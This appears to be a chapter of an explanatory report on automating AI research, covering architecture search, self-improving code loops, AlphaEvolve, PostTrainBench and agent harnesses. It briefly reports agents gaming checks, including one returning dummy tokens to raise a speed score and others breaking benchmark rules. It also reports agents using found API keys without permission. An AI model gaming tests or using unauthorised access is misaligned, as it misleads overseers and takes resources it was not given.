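Even a secure check covers only part of what developers want. R1's last training stage added general instructions and the learned helpfulness reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well people would like its answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The earlier training on checkable problems had left much of its ability to give answers people like undeveloped. DeepSeek found no reliable reward for writing, so it used human-labelled examples and kept reinforcement learning short. It also did little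 reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved little at it as a result.

Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning, as it did in STaR's filter. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rewards that penalise faulty steps even when the final answer is correct. It also reports that using checkable rewards for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than either alone. Rubrics let the reward cover more of the goal, but they also bring back a judge that the model can learn to exploit.

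## Architecture

Neural architecture search (NAS) looks for a good architecture automatically. *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) divides NAS into three parts: a search space that contains the candidates, an algorithm that picks among them, and an estimate of how well each one would perform.

If a network has 20 layers and each can be one of three types, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible architectures. Training them all on a single GPU, at an hour each, would take nearly 400,000 years. A search therefore tries only a small sample and estimates the quality of each candidate using less computation than full training. Dong and colleagues list shortcuts such as training for fewer passes over the data, using a smaller model or dataset, and letting candidates share parameters.

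Regularised evolution, a common search algorithm, keeps a population of architectures, draws a few at random, and copies the best one with a random change. It then scores the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member. Because it removes the oldest rather than the worst, a design that got a lucky score can't stay in the population forever.

### From 800 GPUs to one

In 2009, researchers were already evolving parts of recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. The wider field took notice in late 2016, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller, itself a neural network, described an image classifier layer by layer. A program then built and trained the classifier, and its accuracy on held-out images became the controller's reward. The search trained 12,800 classifiers on CIFAR-10,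 a set of small pictures in ten categories. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, close to that of the best human design of the time. Google researchers later reported that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 537,600 GPU-hours. This is nearly twice as many as SmolLM3's main run used, although the chips were far slower.

Earlier architecture searches spent most of their time training candidate networks from scratch and then discarding them. In 2018, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, by Hieu Pham and colleagues, made every candidate part of one large network. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its parameters, so each new candidate starts mostly trained. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

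*DARTS* (2018), by Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang, also did away with the controller. Where a network could use any of several operations $o_i$, DARTS runs them all and mixes the results:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_i \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}\, o_i(x).$$

With three operations and $\alpha = (1, 0, 0)$, the first gets a weight of 0.58 and the others 0.21 each. These weights vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them. DARTS alternates between adjusting the parameters on training images and $\alpha$ on held-out ones. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest weights and trains the resulting network from scratch. The search took about four GPU-days, and the final network had an error of 2.76%.

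But the best of a small random sample from the same search space had an error of 3.29%, lower than the best of Zoph and Le's 12,800 classifiers. Better training methods explain some of the improvement. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar used shared parameters in random search as well, and its average error fell to 2.85%, almost as good as DARTS.

If randomly chosen architectures do this well, most of the gain must come from the search space. People had limited it to repeated blocks of a few operations that years of manual work had shown to work well on images.

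A narrow search space also rules out some discoveries. DARTS's space for images contained no attention, so searching it could not have produced an image transformer. Woehrle and colleagues argue that such narrow spaces are why people discovered self-attention before NAS did. Networks in their own space, einspaceAR, consist of elementary operations such as additions and matrix multiplications.

A language model should predict each token from the earlier ones, but a search that combines operations freely may produce a model that has access to the token it is predicting. Such a model gets a very low training loss but is useless for writing text. The einspaceAR software tracks which values contain information from later tokens, and masks them or excludes operations that would use them. It also replaces the later tokens with padding and checks that the prediction stays the same. Starting from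 random designs, the search found competitive models, but the transformers used for comparison on language had only 10 to 20 million parameters.

### Searches over transformers

For *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le ran an evolutionary search that started from the 2017 transformer and trained promising candidates for longer. With 7 million parameters, the best design beat the original by 0.7 points on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. The design also matched the large version of the original with 37.6% fewer parameters. Google used it in 2020 for Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but returned to a more ordinary transformer for Meena's successor, LaMDA.

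In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues searched over the basic operations in a transformer's program. Most of the improvement came from two changes. One squared the output of ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. The other added a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, to the inputs of attention. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched a transformer's performance with a third of the training compute.

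Later large models adopted little of this. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 models use the squared ReLU. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 use Swish, a function that an automated search at Google found in 2017, though people had already proposed it under another name. Neither Llama nor DeepSeek-V3 uses Primer's convolutions or the Evolved Transformer's layout.

### Language models that write architectures

A language model can write the code for a new kind of layer, so researchers don't have to list the options in advance. Most architecture searches done this way focus on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The summary loses detail, and researchers are still looking for the best way to update it.

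The best-known system is ASI-Arch, which Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, started from a human-designed form of linear attention called DeltaNet. One agent proposed a change and wrote the code, a second trained the model and fixed errors, and a third analysed the results. Over 20,000 GPU-hours, the system tried 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters. It selected them by

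$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\big].$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet and run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no change. $J$ is a language model's rating of the design on a ten-point scale, converted to a number between 0 and 1. DeltaNet is set at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, at 10. Liu, Nan and colleagues included the rating to prevent reward hacking, but it can affect the fitness more than the loss does. Going from 5 to 10 adds 0.19 to the fitness, while even an unlimited improvement in the loss adds at most 0.17.

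The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because the most likely explanation was that the model had access to future tokens. This precaution is sensible, but it would also discard a real improvement of that size.

The team retested the promising designs at 340 million parameters and rated 105 of them state of the art. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points on 16 benchmarks, while Mamba2, a human design, beat it by 0.34.

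The paper presented ASI-Arch as the first artificial superintelligence for AI research. Critics called this absurdly boastful, and some suspected that the winning designs had been lucky. Luck matters a lot in the first stage, because if 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores had random errors, the top one would typically score more than three standard deviations above the average. Retesting at a larger size removes most of this effect, so luck in the first stage can't explain all 105 winning designs.

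Speed is a more serious problem. At 1.3 billion parameters, the five finalists trained 18% to 32% slower than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could have trained on about 18 billion tokens in the time the fastest finalist took to train on its 15 billion, so comparing the models at equal tokens favours the new designs.

The paper also claims a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of state-of-the-art designs grew in proportion to the compute used. This doesn't show that the designs kept improving. If a constant 6% of designs beat a fixed baseline, the number that beat it grows in a straight line even if later designs are no better than earlier ones.

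An analysis of ASI-Arch's 1,773 designs attributed 51.7% of the influence on them to a library of human research, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original ideas. For the best 105 designs, original ideas accounted for only 6.6%. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes a similar limit on originality in language models generally, whose proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data.

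### The strongest results of 2026

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used fewer trials, larger models and a stricter comparison. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra each received a profile of a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. They shared 80 attempts, and copies whose ideas had recently beaten the record got more turns. Two reviewers checked each proposal. The team trained 63 candidates with 150 million parameters each.

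The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a human design. The selection score averaged a candidate's improvements over GDN2 in three areas: predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a long passage. A candidate could take at most 1.2 times as long as GDN2 per training step, and a design that needed more computation per token got fewer training tokens. These limits avoid the main weakness of ASI-Arch's comparison.

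The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2. GDN2 stores information in a matrix and reads it out according to the current query. CFDN also has a vector that supplies the same context to every query. After each token, CFDN first uses the prediction error to update the vector, then updates the matrix to correct the remaining error. Four agents developed this design in turn. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made the other two measures worse, so the last agent reversed the order.

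At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN beat GDN2 in every category, including common-sense questions, where it scored 54.5% to GDN2's 52.7%. The disciplinary profiles and the agents' private notes may also have helped. The full team's best selection score was 1.04, compared with 0.54 without the profiles and 0.56 without the notes. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck could explain part of the difference.

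Other searches rearrange whole layers. *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional search to find new mixtures of known layer types in small models, then scaled up the best. From 350 million to 8 billion parameters, the resulting models consistently had a lower loss than models with Llama 3.2's architecture, and up to about 2% better average accuracy on other tests.

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents spend 24 hours rearranging known parts into new architectures. The agents tested candidates with millions of parameters and produced 14 architectures. At 1 billion parameters, two of these improved accuracy over Llama 3.2, a standard human design, by 2.4% and 3.8%. In a separate experiment, 20 agents had to invent new attention mechanisms. Their best designs fell short of the best human results by 2.3% and 2.6%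 on two tasks with long texts.

A language model can also define the search space for a conventional algorithm. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the language model designs a network and marks which modules can vary, and the algorithm then tries combinations. The language model's own proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, after which the algorithm improved on them. Weaker language models sometimes failed to set up a usable search space.

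### Small winners and large models

Almost all of these searches choose between small models, and the best small model may not have the best architecture for a large one. Take two invented designs whose losses depend on training compute $C$, measured in multiples of a small trial:

$$L_A = 2 + C^{-0.10}, \qquad L_B = 2 + 1.2\,C^{-0.14}.$$

| Compute, $C$ | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
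| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 | A |
| 10 | 2.794 | 2.869 | A |
| 100 | 2.631 | 2.630 | B, barely |
| 10,000 | 2.398 | 2.331 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 2.251 | 2.173 | B |

B starts out worse than A but improves faster, and overtakes it at about 95 times the compute of the small trial. A search that only ran small trials would discard B. A second trial with ten times the compute would show A's lead falling from 0.200 to 0.075, a sign that B might overtake it. But the search would then need much more compute, and random differences between runs could hide the trend.

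Real searches have to extrapolate much further than this. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. By that measure, K2-Horizon's largest model took about 18 million times as much compute as one of ASI-Arch's first trials, and about 3,000 times as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter version of CFDN.

There is direct evidence that rankings change. Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures, including the Evolved Transformer, in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), and found that the best one could differ from one scale to another. Liu, An and colleagues trained CFDN and three human designs at two sizes, with these results:

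| Architecture | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 150M | 1.3B | Common-sense accuracy, 150M | 1.3B | Retrieval accuracy, 150M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 35.15 | 16.27 | 42.88% | 53.73% | 16.94% | 54.99% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 34.63 | 16.05 | 41.94% | 53.90% | 22.03% | 59.11% |
| GDN2 | 34.93 | 16.05 | 43.60% | 52.65% | 25.79% | 66.86% |
| CFDN | 33.84 | 15.74 | 43.29% | 54.53% | 29.76% | 67.29% |

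Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so lower is better. On common-sense questions, GDN2 went from first to last and Kimi Delta Attention from last to second. The differences are small, so noise may explain some of the changes in rank, but a search that relied on this score at 150 million parameters would still have picked the wrong design.

The other two rankings barely changed, though CFDN's lead over GDN2 shrank. Its perplexity was 3.1% lower than GDN2's at the small size and 1.9% lower at the large one, and its lead in retrieval fell from 4.0 points to 0.4. The search had used a quicker retrieval test, which led to a good design but greatly exaggerated its advantage, showing a lead of 21 points.

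Several results suggest that designs found at small scale often work at larger scale. Composer's designs kept their advantage up to 8 billion parameters, and Primer's savings grew with compute. Pepe and colleagues report that one of their designs improved 54% faster with scale than Llama 3.2. However, researchers are more likely to publish designs that scaled well than ones that didn't, and none of these tests used nearly as much compute as training a frontier model.

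Nvidia avoided much of the problem by searching for changes to a model that was already large. Its Puzzle method trains replacements for each layer that need less compute, such as a narrower version or one without attention. It then picks the combination that best preserves quality within limits on speed and memory. In 2025 Nvidia used Puzzle to shrink Llama 3.1 from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, producing Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Reducing the compute needed to run an existing model is easier than finding an architecture for a more capable one.

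### Who designs frontier architectures

The large open models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that a young researcher had the idea after studying how attention designs had developed, and that a team then spent months making it work. Acun and colleagues say that earlier work on mixing layer types was also manual. In December 2025, Weston and Foerster described AI that improves its own architecture as "still in its infancy".

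The companies that make the leading closed models have not disclosed who or what designed the architectures. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023, citing competition and safety. These companies may be using automated search, since they have far more compute than the academic groups that publish on it, but outsiders can't tell whether search has contributed to a released model.

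## Training and systems code

There is public evidence that automated search has helped improve the code that trains leading closed models. In 2025 Google reported that an AI system had found a faster low-level routine for its Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. The same system also improved the systems code that assigns work to machines in Google's data centres.

Language models can now propose edits to code that are worth trying, which makes a simple loop possible:

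1. A language model reads the current program and the results so far, and edits the program.
2. A fixed test runs the new version and gives it a score.
3. A rule keeps the new version if it scores better, and otherwise restores the old one.
4. The loop starts again from the surviving version.

If $c_t$ is the program at round $t$, $c'$ is the edited version and $S$ is the score, then

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c' & \text{if } S(c') > S(c_t),\\ c_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

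### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) builds this loop from three files. The first prepares the training data and computes the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model, the optimiser and the training procedure, and the agent may rewrite any of it. The human edits the third, which contains plain-language instructions on what the agent should do, what it must leave alone and when it should stop.

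Each training run lasts five minutes on one GPU, which allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes models with different vocabularies comparable. For example, one model might split 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.5. They predict the text equally well and get the same score:

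$$\frac{250\times 2.0}{1000\,\ln 2} = \frac{200\times 2.5}{1000\,\ln 2} \approx 0.72.$$

The five-minute time limit penalises designs that train slowly, whereas ASI-Arch's comparison did not, because it gave each design the same number of tokens. The limit also makes the results depend on the hardware, because a faster chip can do more training in five minutes.

In a run shown in the project's repository, the agent tried 83 edits and kept 15. Karpathy also left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that this agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

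Karpathy then applied these improvements to a 24-layer model in nanochat, a project for training small chat models cheaply. The project tracks how long eight H100 chips take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 evaluations. *nanochat* puts the cost of a two-hour run at about $48, compared with $43,000 for the original GPT-2. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the agent's changes cut the time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Much of the gain came from needing less data, with 8.7 training tokens per parameter instead of 9.5.

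The changes therefore worked on a model twice as deep as the one the agent had tuned. But the largest gain on the same leaderboard came from people. Earlier that month, a contributor found that Nvidia's ClimbMix data worked better than the existing training data, and switching to it cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this discovery, because it isn't allowed to change the data.

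Short runs can also favour the wrong settings. The agent kept 15 edits, and one of them halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000 to fit more updates into five minutes. In February, Karpathy had sped up the training of a 26-layer model by doubling the batch from 524,000 tokens, a size that suited 12-layer models but not larger ones.

Chance affects the scores too. When Karpathy trained one model seven times with the same command, its score on the 22 evaluations ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and only four of the seven runs beat GPT-2. The loss on unseen text, which autoresearch uses, is less noisy, but a loop that accepts every apparent improvement will still accept some that are due to chance. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, checked for this by removing one change at a time. In its most thorough round, which also retuned some settings, removing components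 that had slowed training shortened the record by about 20 training steps.

Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the older field of automated tuning and architecture search. He replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from previous experiments and use the internet. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026) argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes much faster. The edits that Garry's List reproduces support this, since nearly all of them change a number.

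Karpathy agreed in that discussion that the agent seems to default to tuning unless its instructions are more specific. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in another project that trains small models quickly. The agent then wrote and tested new architecture code, some of which helped, and the time fell from 1.80 hours to 1.65. So the agent can go beyond tuning, but here a person told it where to find the ideas.

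The experiment under discussion gave the agent 16 GPUs. It could run a dozen trials at once, which made it easier to see how settings interacted. One commenter calculated that it reached the single-GPU result in an eighth of the time, using twice as much total GPU time.

### AlphaEvolve

Autoresearch follows a single line of edits, so it can get stuck. Suppose a routine takes 100 milliseconds. Rearranging its data in memory slows it to 103, but a second edit that only works with the new arrangement brings it down to 90. A loop that keeps only immediate improvements discards the first edit, so it misses the second unless the language model proposes both together.

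Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that reduces this risk by evolving many programs at once. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists what a human programmer has to supply: instructions for the task, a first program and an evaluator that scores new ones. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
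2. A language model proposes changes to one of them. Gemini Flash, a fast model, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the stronger Gemini Pro supplies more insightful ones.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The program and its score go into the database, where they can inspire later rounds.

*ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the database ranks programs by score and other measures, such as diversity, and deletes some when it is full. One way to preserve diversity is to evolve separate populations, called islands, so that an early success doesn't take over all of them. Another, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each group. In the example above, the 103-millisecond version could survive this way until a later edit made use of it.

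Google has deployed many of the resulting programs. The last three rows below come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average |
| How a Gemini routine divides up large matrix multiplications | Routine 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
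| Low-level GPU instructions for FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Rules for what to keep in a cache, a small fast memory | Found in two days, where people had previously needed months |
| How Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data | Ratio of data written to data requested down 20% |
| A large transformer at the payments company Klarna | Training twice as fast, with better quality |

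These are the companies' own figures, but several describe systems in daily use, which makes them better evidence than a benchmark score. The scheduling rule had been running for over a year when Google reported it. According to the 2026 update, AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing Google's next TPU chips. A rewritten circuit has to pass checks that it still computes the same thing before it can go into a chip.

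The two Gemini figures also show how little a large local gain can do for a whole training run. If a routine takes up a share $f$ of the training time and becomes $s$ times as fast, then

$$\frac{T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{old}}} = 1 - f + \frac{f}{s}.$$

By Amdahl's law, if making a routine 1.23 times as fast saved 1% of training time, the routine took up about 5% of that time ($f \approx 0.053$). Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

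AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it has slightly sped up the training of the models it depends on. The time it saves experts may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

### Anthropic's speed test

Before release, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

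The trend between models is informative because the task and the checks stayed the same. The comparison with people is less clear, because it gives the time a researcher needs to reach a 4-fold speedup, not how far one could get in a month. People can also achieve large speedups on small programs given enough time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, nearly all of them human, cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The two speedups aren't directly comparable, since the programs started with different amounts of room for improvement.

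Anthropic makes the same point about its own figure, warning that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from the code for a large run already. Amdahl's law adds a further limit. If an agent made one part of a training run 52 times as fast, and that part took up 10% of the time, the whole run would be only 1.11 times as fast:

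$$\frac{1}{0.9 + 0.1/52} \approx 1.11.$$

Estimates of overall progress are therefore much lower. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

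METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, based mainly on its performance on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

### Why code moved fastest

A faster routine that computes the same numbers leaves the trained model unchanged, so a program can test it without training anything, just by checking that the outputs match and that it runs faster. A new data mixture or architecture changes the model, so testing it takes a training run. ASI-Arch used an average of 11 GPU-hours per design, while a test of a single routine can finish in seconds.

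A language model can also edit code in minutes, and the previous version is still there if the test fails. The models were already good at programming.

Some edits to a training script lack these advantages. Many of the edits autoresearch kept were changes to the architecture or the optimiser's settings, so each one needed a training run. Five-minute runs made the feedback quick but somewhat less reliable. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion asked how anyone could know that a change that helps in the first five minutes won't limit the model's eventual quality.

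Karpathy thinks agents can do this kind of research on any measure that is quick to evaluate, or that has a quick substitute such as training a smaller model. He expects every leading lab to have groups of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He concedes that this is much more complex at scale, since a leading lab's training code is far longer than autoresearch's 630 lines. Muon, an optimizer devised by people, shows that an idea tested on small models can also work on large ones. It began as an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun and was later used to train Kimi K2.

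However, an agent can raise its speed score by skipping work that a mechanical test doesn't check, as the agent in HackBench did when it returned dummy tokens. People also care about qualities that are hard to score. Before accepting an entry, nanochat's maintainers consider whether it makes the code much longer or more obscure, and they require it to work for models of other depths.

### Benchmarks of research engineering

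Two well-known tests of the underlying skills no longer distinguish between the best models. In SWE-bench, a model is given a real bug report and the code it refers to, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published result from the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that AI systems had saturated the test 15 months later.

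*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is harder because agents must produce a better model instead of working code. Each agent got a small base model, a test on which to improve the model's score, and ten hours with one H100 chip. The agents received no starter code, training data or settings, so they had to choose data and objectives as well as write the training code. Each agent faced 28 tasks, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests.

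In one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma 3 to write Python functions. The agent found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test questions. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and scored 28.7%. It used the remaining time to train again on 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%, up from zero. The attempt took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in model fees.

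The overall score is an average in which each test $i$ has a weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}},$$

where the two scores are those of the developers' own finished models and of the base models. A point on competition mathematics, where the developers had gained 27.5 points, therefore counts about three times as much as a point on function calling, where they had gained 83.5.

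In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for the developers' official versions. The base models scored 18.1 when given a few worked examples in the prompt, so much of the agent's gain may have come from teaching them the expected format. Agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One agent trained SmolLM3 to 91% on function calling, while Hugging Face's own version scored 84%.

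Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results from November for agents that trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Official model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 26.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Creative writing | 49.2 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Function calling | 84.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 |
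| School mathematics | 82.2 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 76.4 |
| Health advice | 29.6 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 34.9 |
| Programming | 70.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
| Weighted average | 44.8 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 30.3 |

The base model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap to the official model. In March, the best agent had closed 36% of the equivalent gap, though that was an average over four base models. PostTrainBench is not yet saturated, and results are still uneven, with Kimi K3 beating the official model on health advice but scoring zero on function calling.

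The official model's task is also harder, because a single set of parameters has to do well on all seven tests and on much else, whereas an agent trains a separate model for each test. But the developers had far more than ten hours on one chip, since official training after pretraining can take thousands of GPU-hours.

The rules forbid training on the test questions or submitting a different model. A language model checks for violations, and any run it flags gets the base model's score. Besides breaking these rules, some agents found API keys, which give access to paid AI services, and used them to generate training data without permission.

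Some of the recent progress on PostTrainBench has come from organising the agents' work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative attempts at preparing data and saves useful findings for later attempts, while AutoTrainess gives the agent explicit procedures for planning, training, evaluation and record-keeping. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks so that a model can learn from its own attempts how to train other models.

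## The code that runs an AI agent

DataMaster and AutoTrainess help an agent train models by changing its harness, the software around the agent's own model, while leaving that model's parameters unchanged. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of a harness, but most harnesses have the parts listed below. AI agents made all the edits in the last column, either in the *Self-Harness* experiments or in those of *BOXBOX* (2026), where agents try to make software run faster.

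| Part | What it does | An agent's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the model how to work | When a speed-up is close to the noise, time the old and new versions alternately |
| Tools | Carry out requests, such as running a command | Wait longer for a command to finish, so that the model has to ask less often |
| Memory | Determines how much of the earlier work the model sees | Condense the history once it contains too many messages |
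| Control loop | Calls the model and decides what happens next | After 50 tool messages, tell the model to stop repeating itself and take the smallest remaining step |
| Checks | Test the work before the agent stops | If exploring has not produced the required file, start building and testing |
| Recovery | Deals with errors | Restore a command-line session that has closed |

### One task under two harnesses

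In one of the *Self-Harness* tasks, an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 had to write a script called extract.js. The original harness included an instruction to inspect errors and adapt. The agent wrote the script but then could not overwrite or edit it. It kept trying, eventually deleted the file and stopped, and failed the test because the script was missing.

The improved harness added a message whenever a tool call failed, telling the model to find the missing file and create it immediately. This time the agent recreated the script, fixed the part that read the data, checked the output and left the file in place. The model's parameters were the same in both attempts.

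The choice of harness can greatly affect how well an agent performs. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13.9% of them in the worst harness listed and 37.6% in the best. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% in its worst harness and 81.8% in its best.

An agent can edit a harness in minutes because the model doesn't need to be trained. In a typical search, Lee and colleagues tested about 60 harnesses in a few hours. Developers can also improve the harness around a model whose parameters they cannot access.

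### From proof to testing

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. If $c$ is the current program, $c'$ the rewrite and $U$ the utility, it needs a proof that

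$$\mathbb{E}[U(c')] > \mathbb{E}[U(c)].$$

Nobody can supply such proofs for a realistic AI agent. A new testing tool, for example, might improve one model's results but worsen those of another model that was trained with different tools. To prove that the tool helps, one would have to show how a model with billions of parameters will use it on tasks that nobody has seen yet.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

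1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A language model reads the record of the parent's attempt at a benchmark task and describes one general improvement, in the style of a bug report.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140.
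5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent that solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks and already has $n_i$ working children becomes a parent with probability proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick it. Like AlphaEvolve's database, the archive allows for changes that only improve scores later. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

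After 80 rounds, the best agent could replace part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. If its fix was empty or changed only the test files, it also rejected the fix and tried again. The table shows results for this agent and three reduced versions of the system on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
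| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the latest working agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent always chosen as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on agents getting better at improving themselves. When the unimproved starting agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. A two-week run of the full system cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version with the unimproved agent. Testing probably accounts for much of the expense, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

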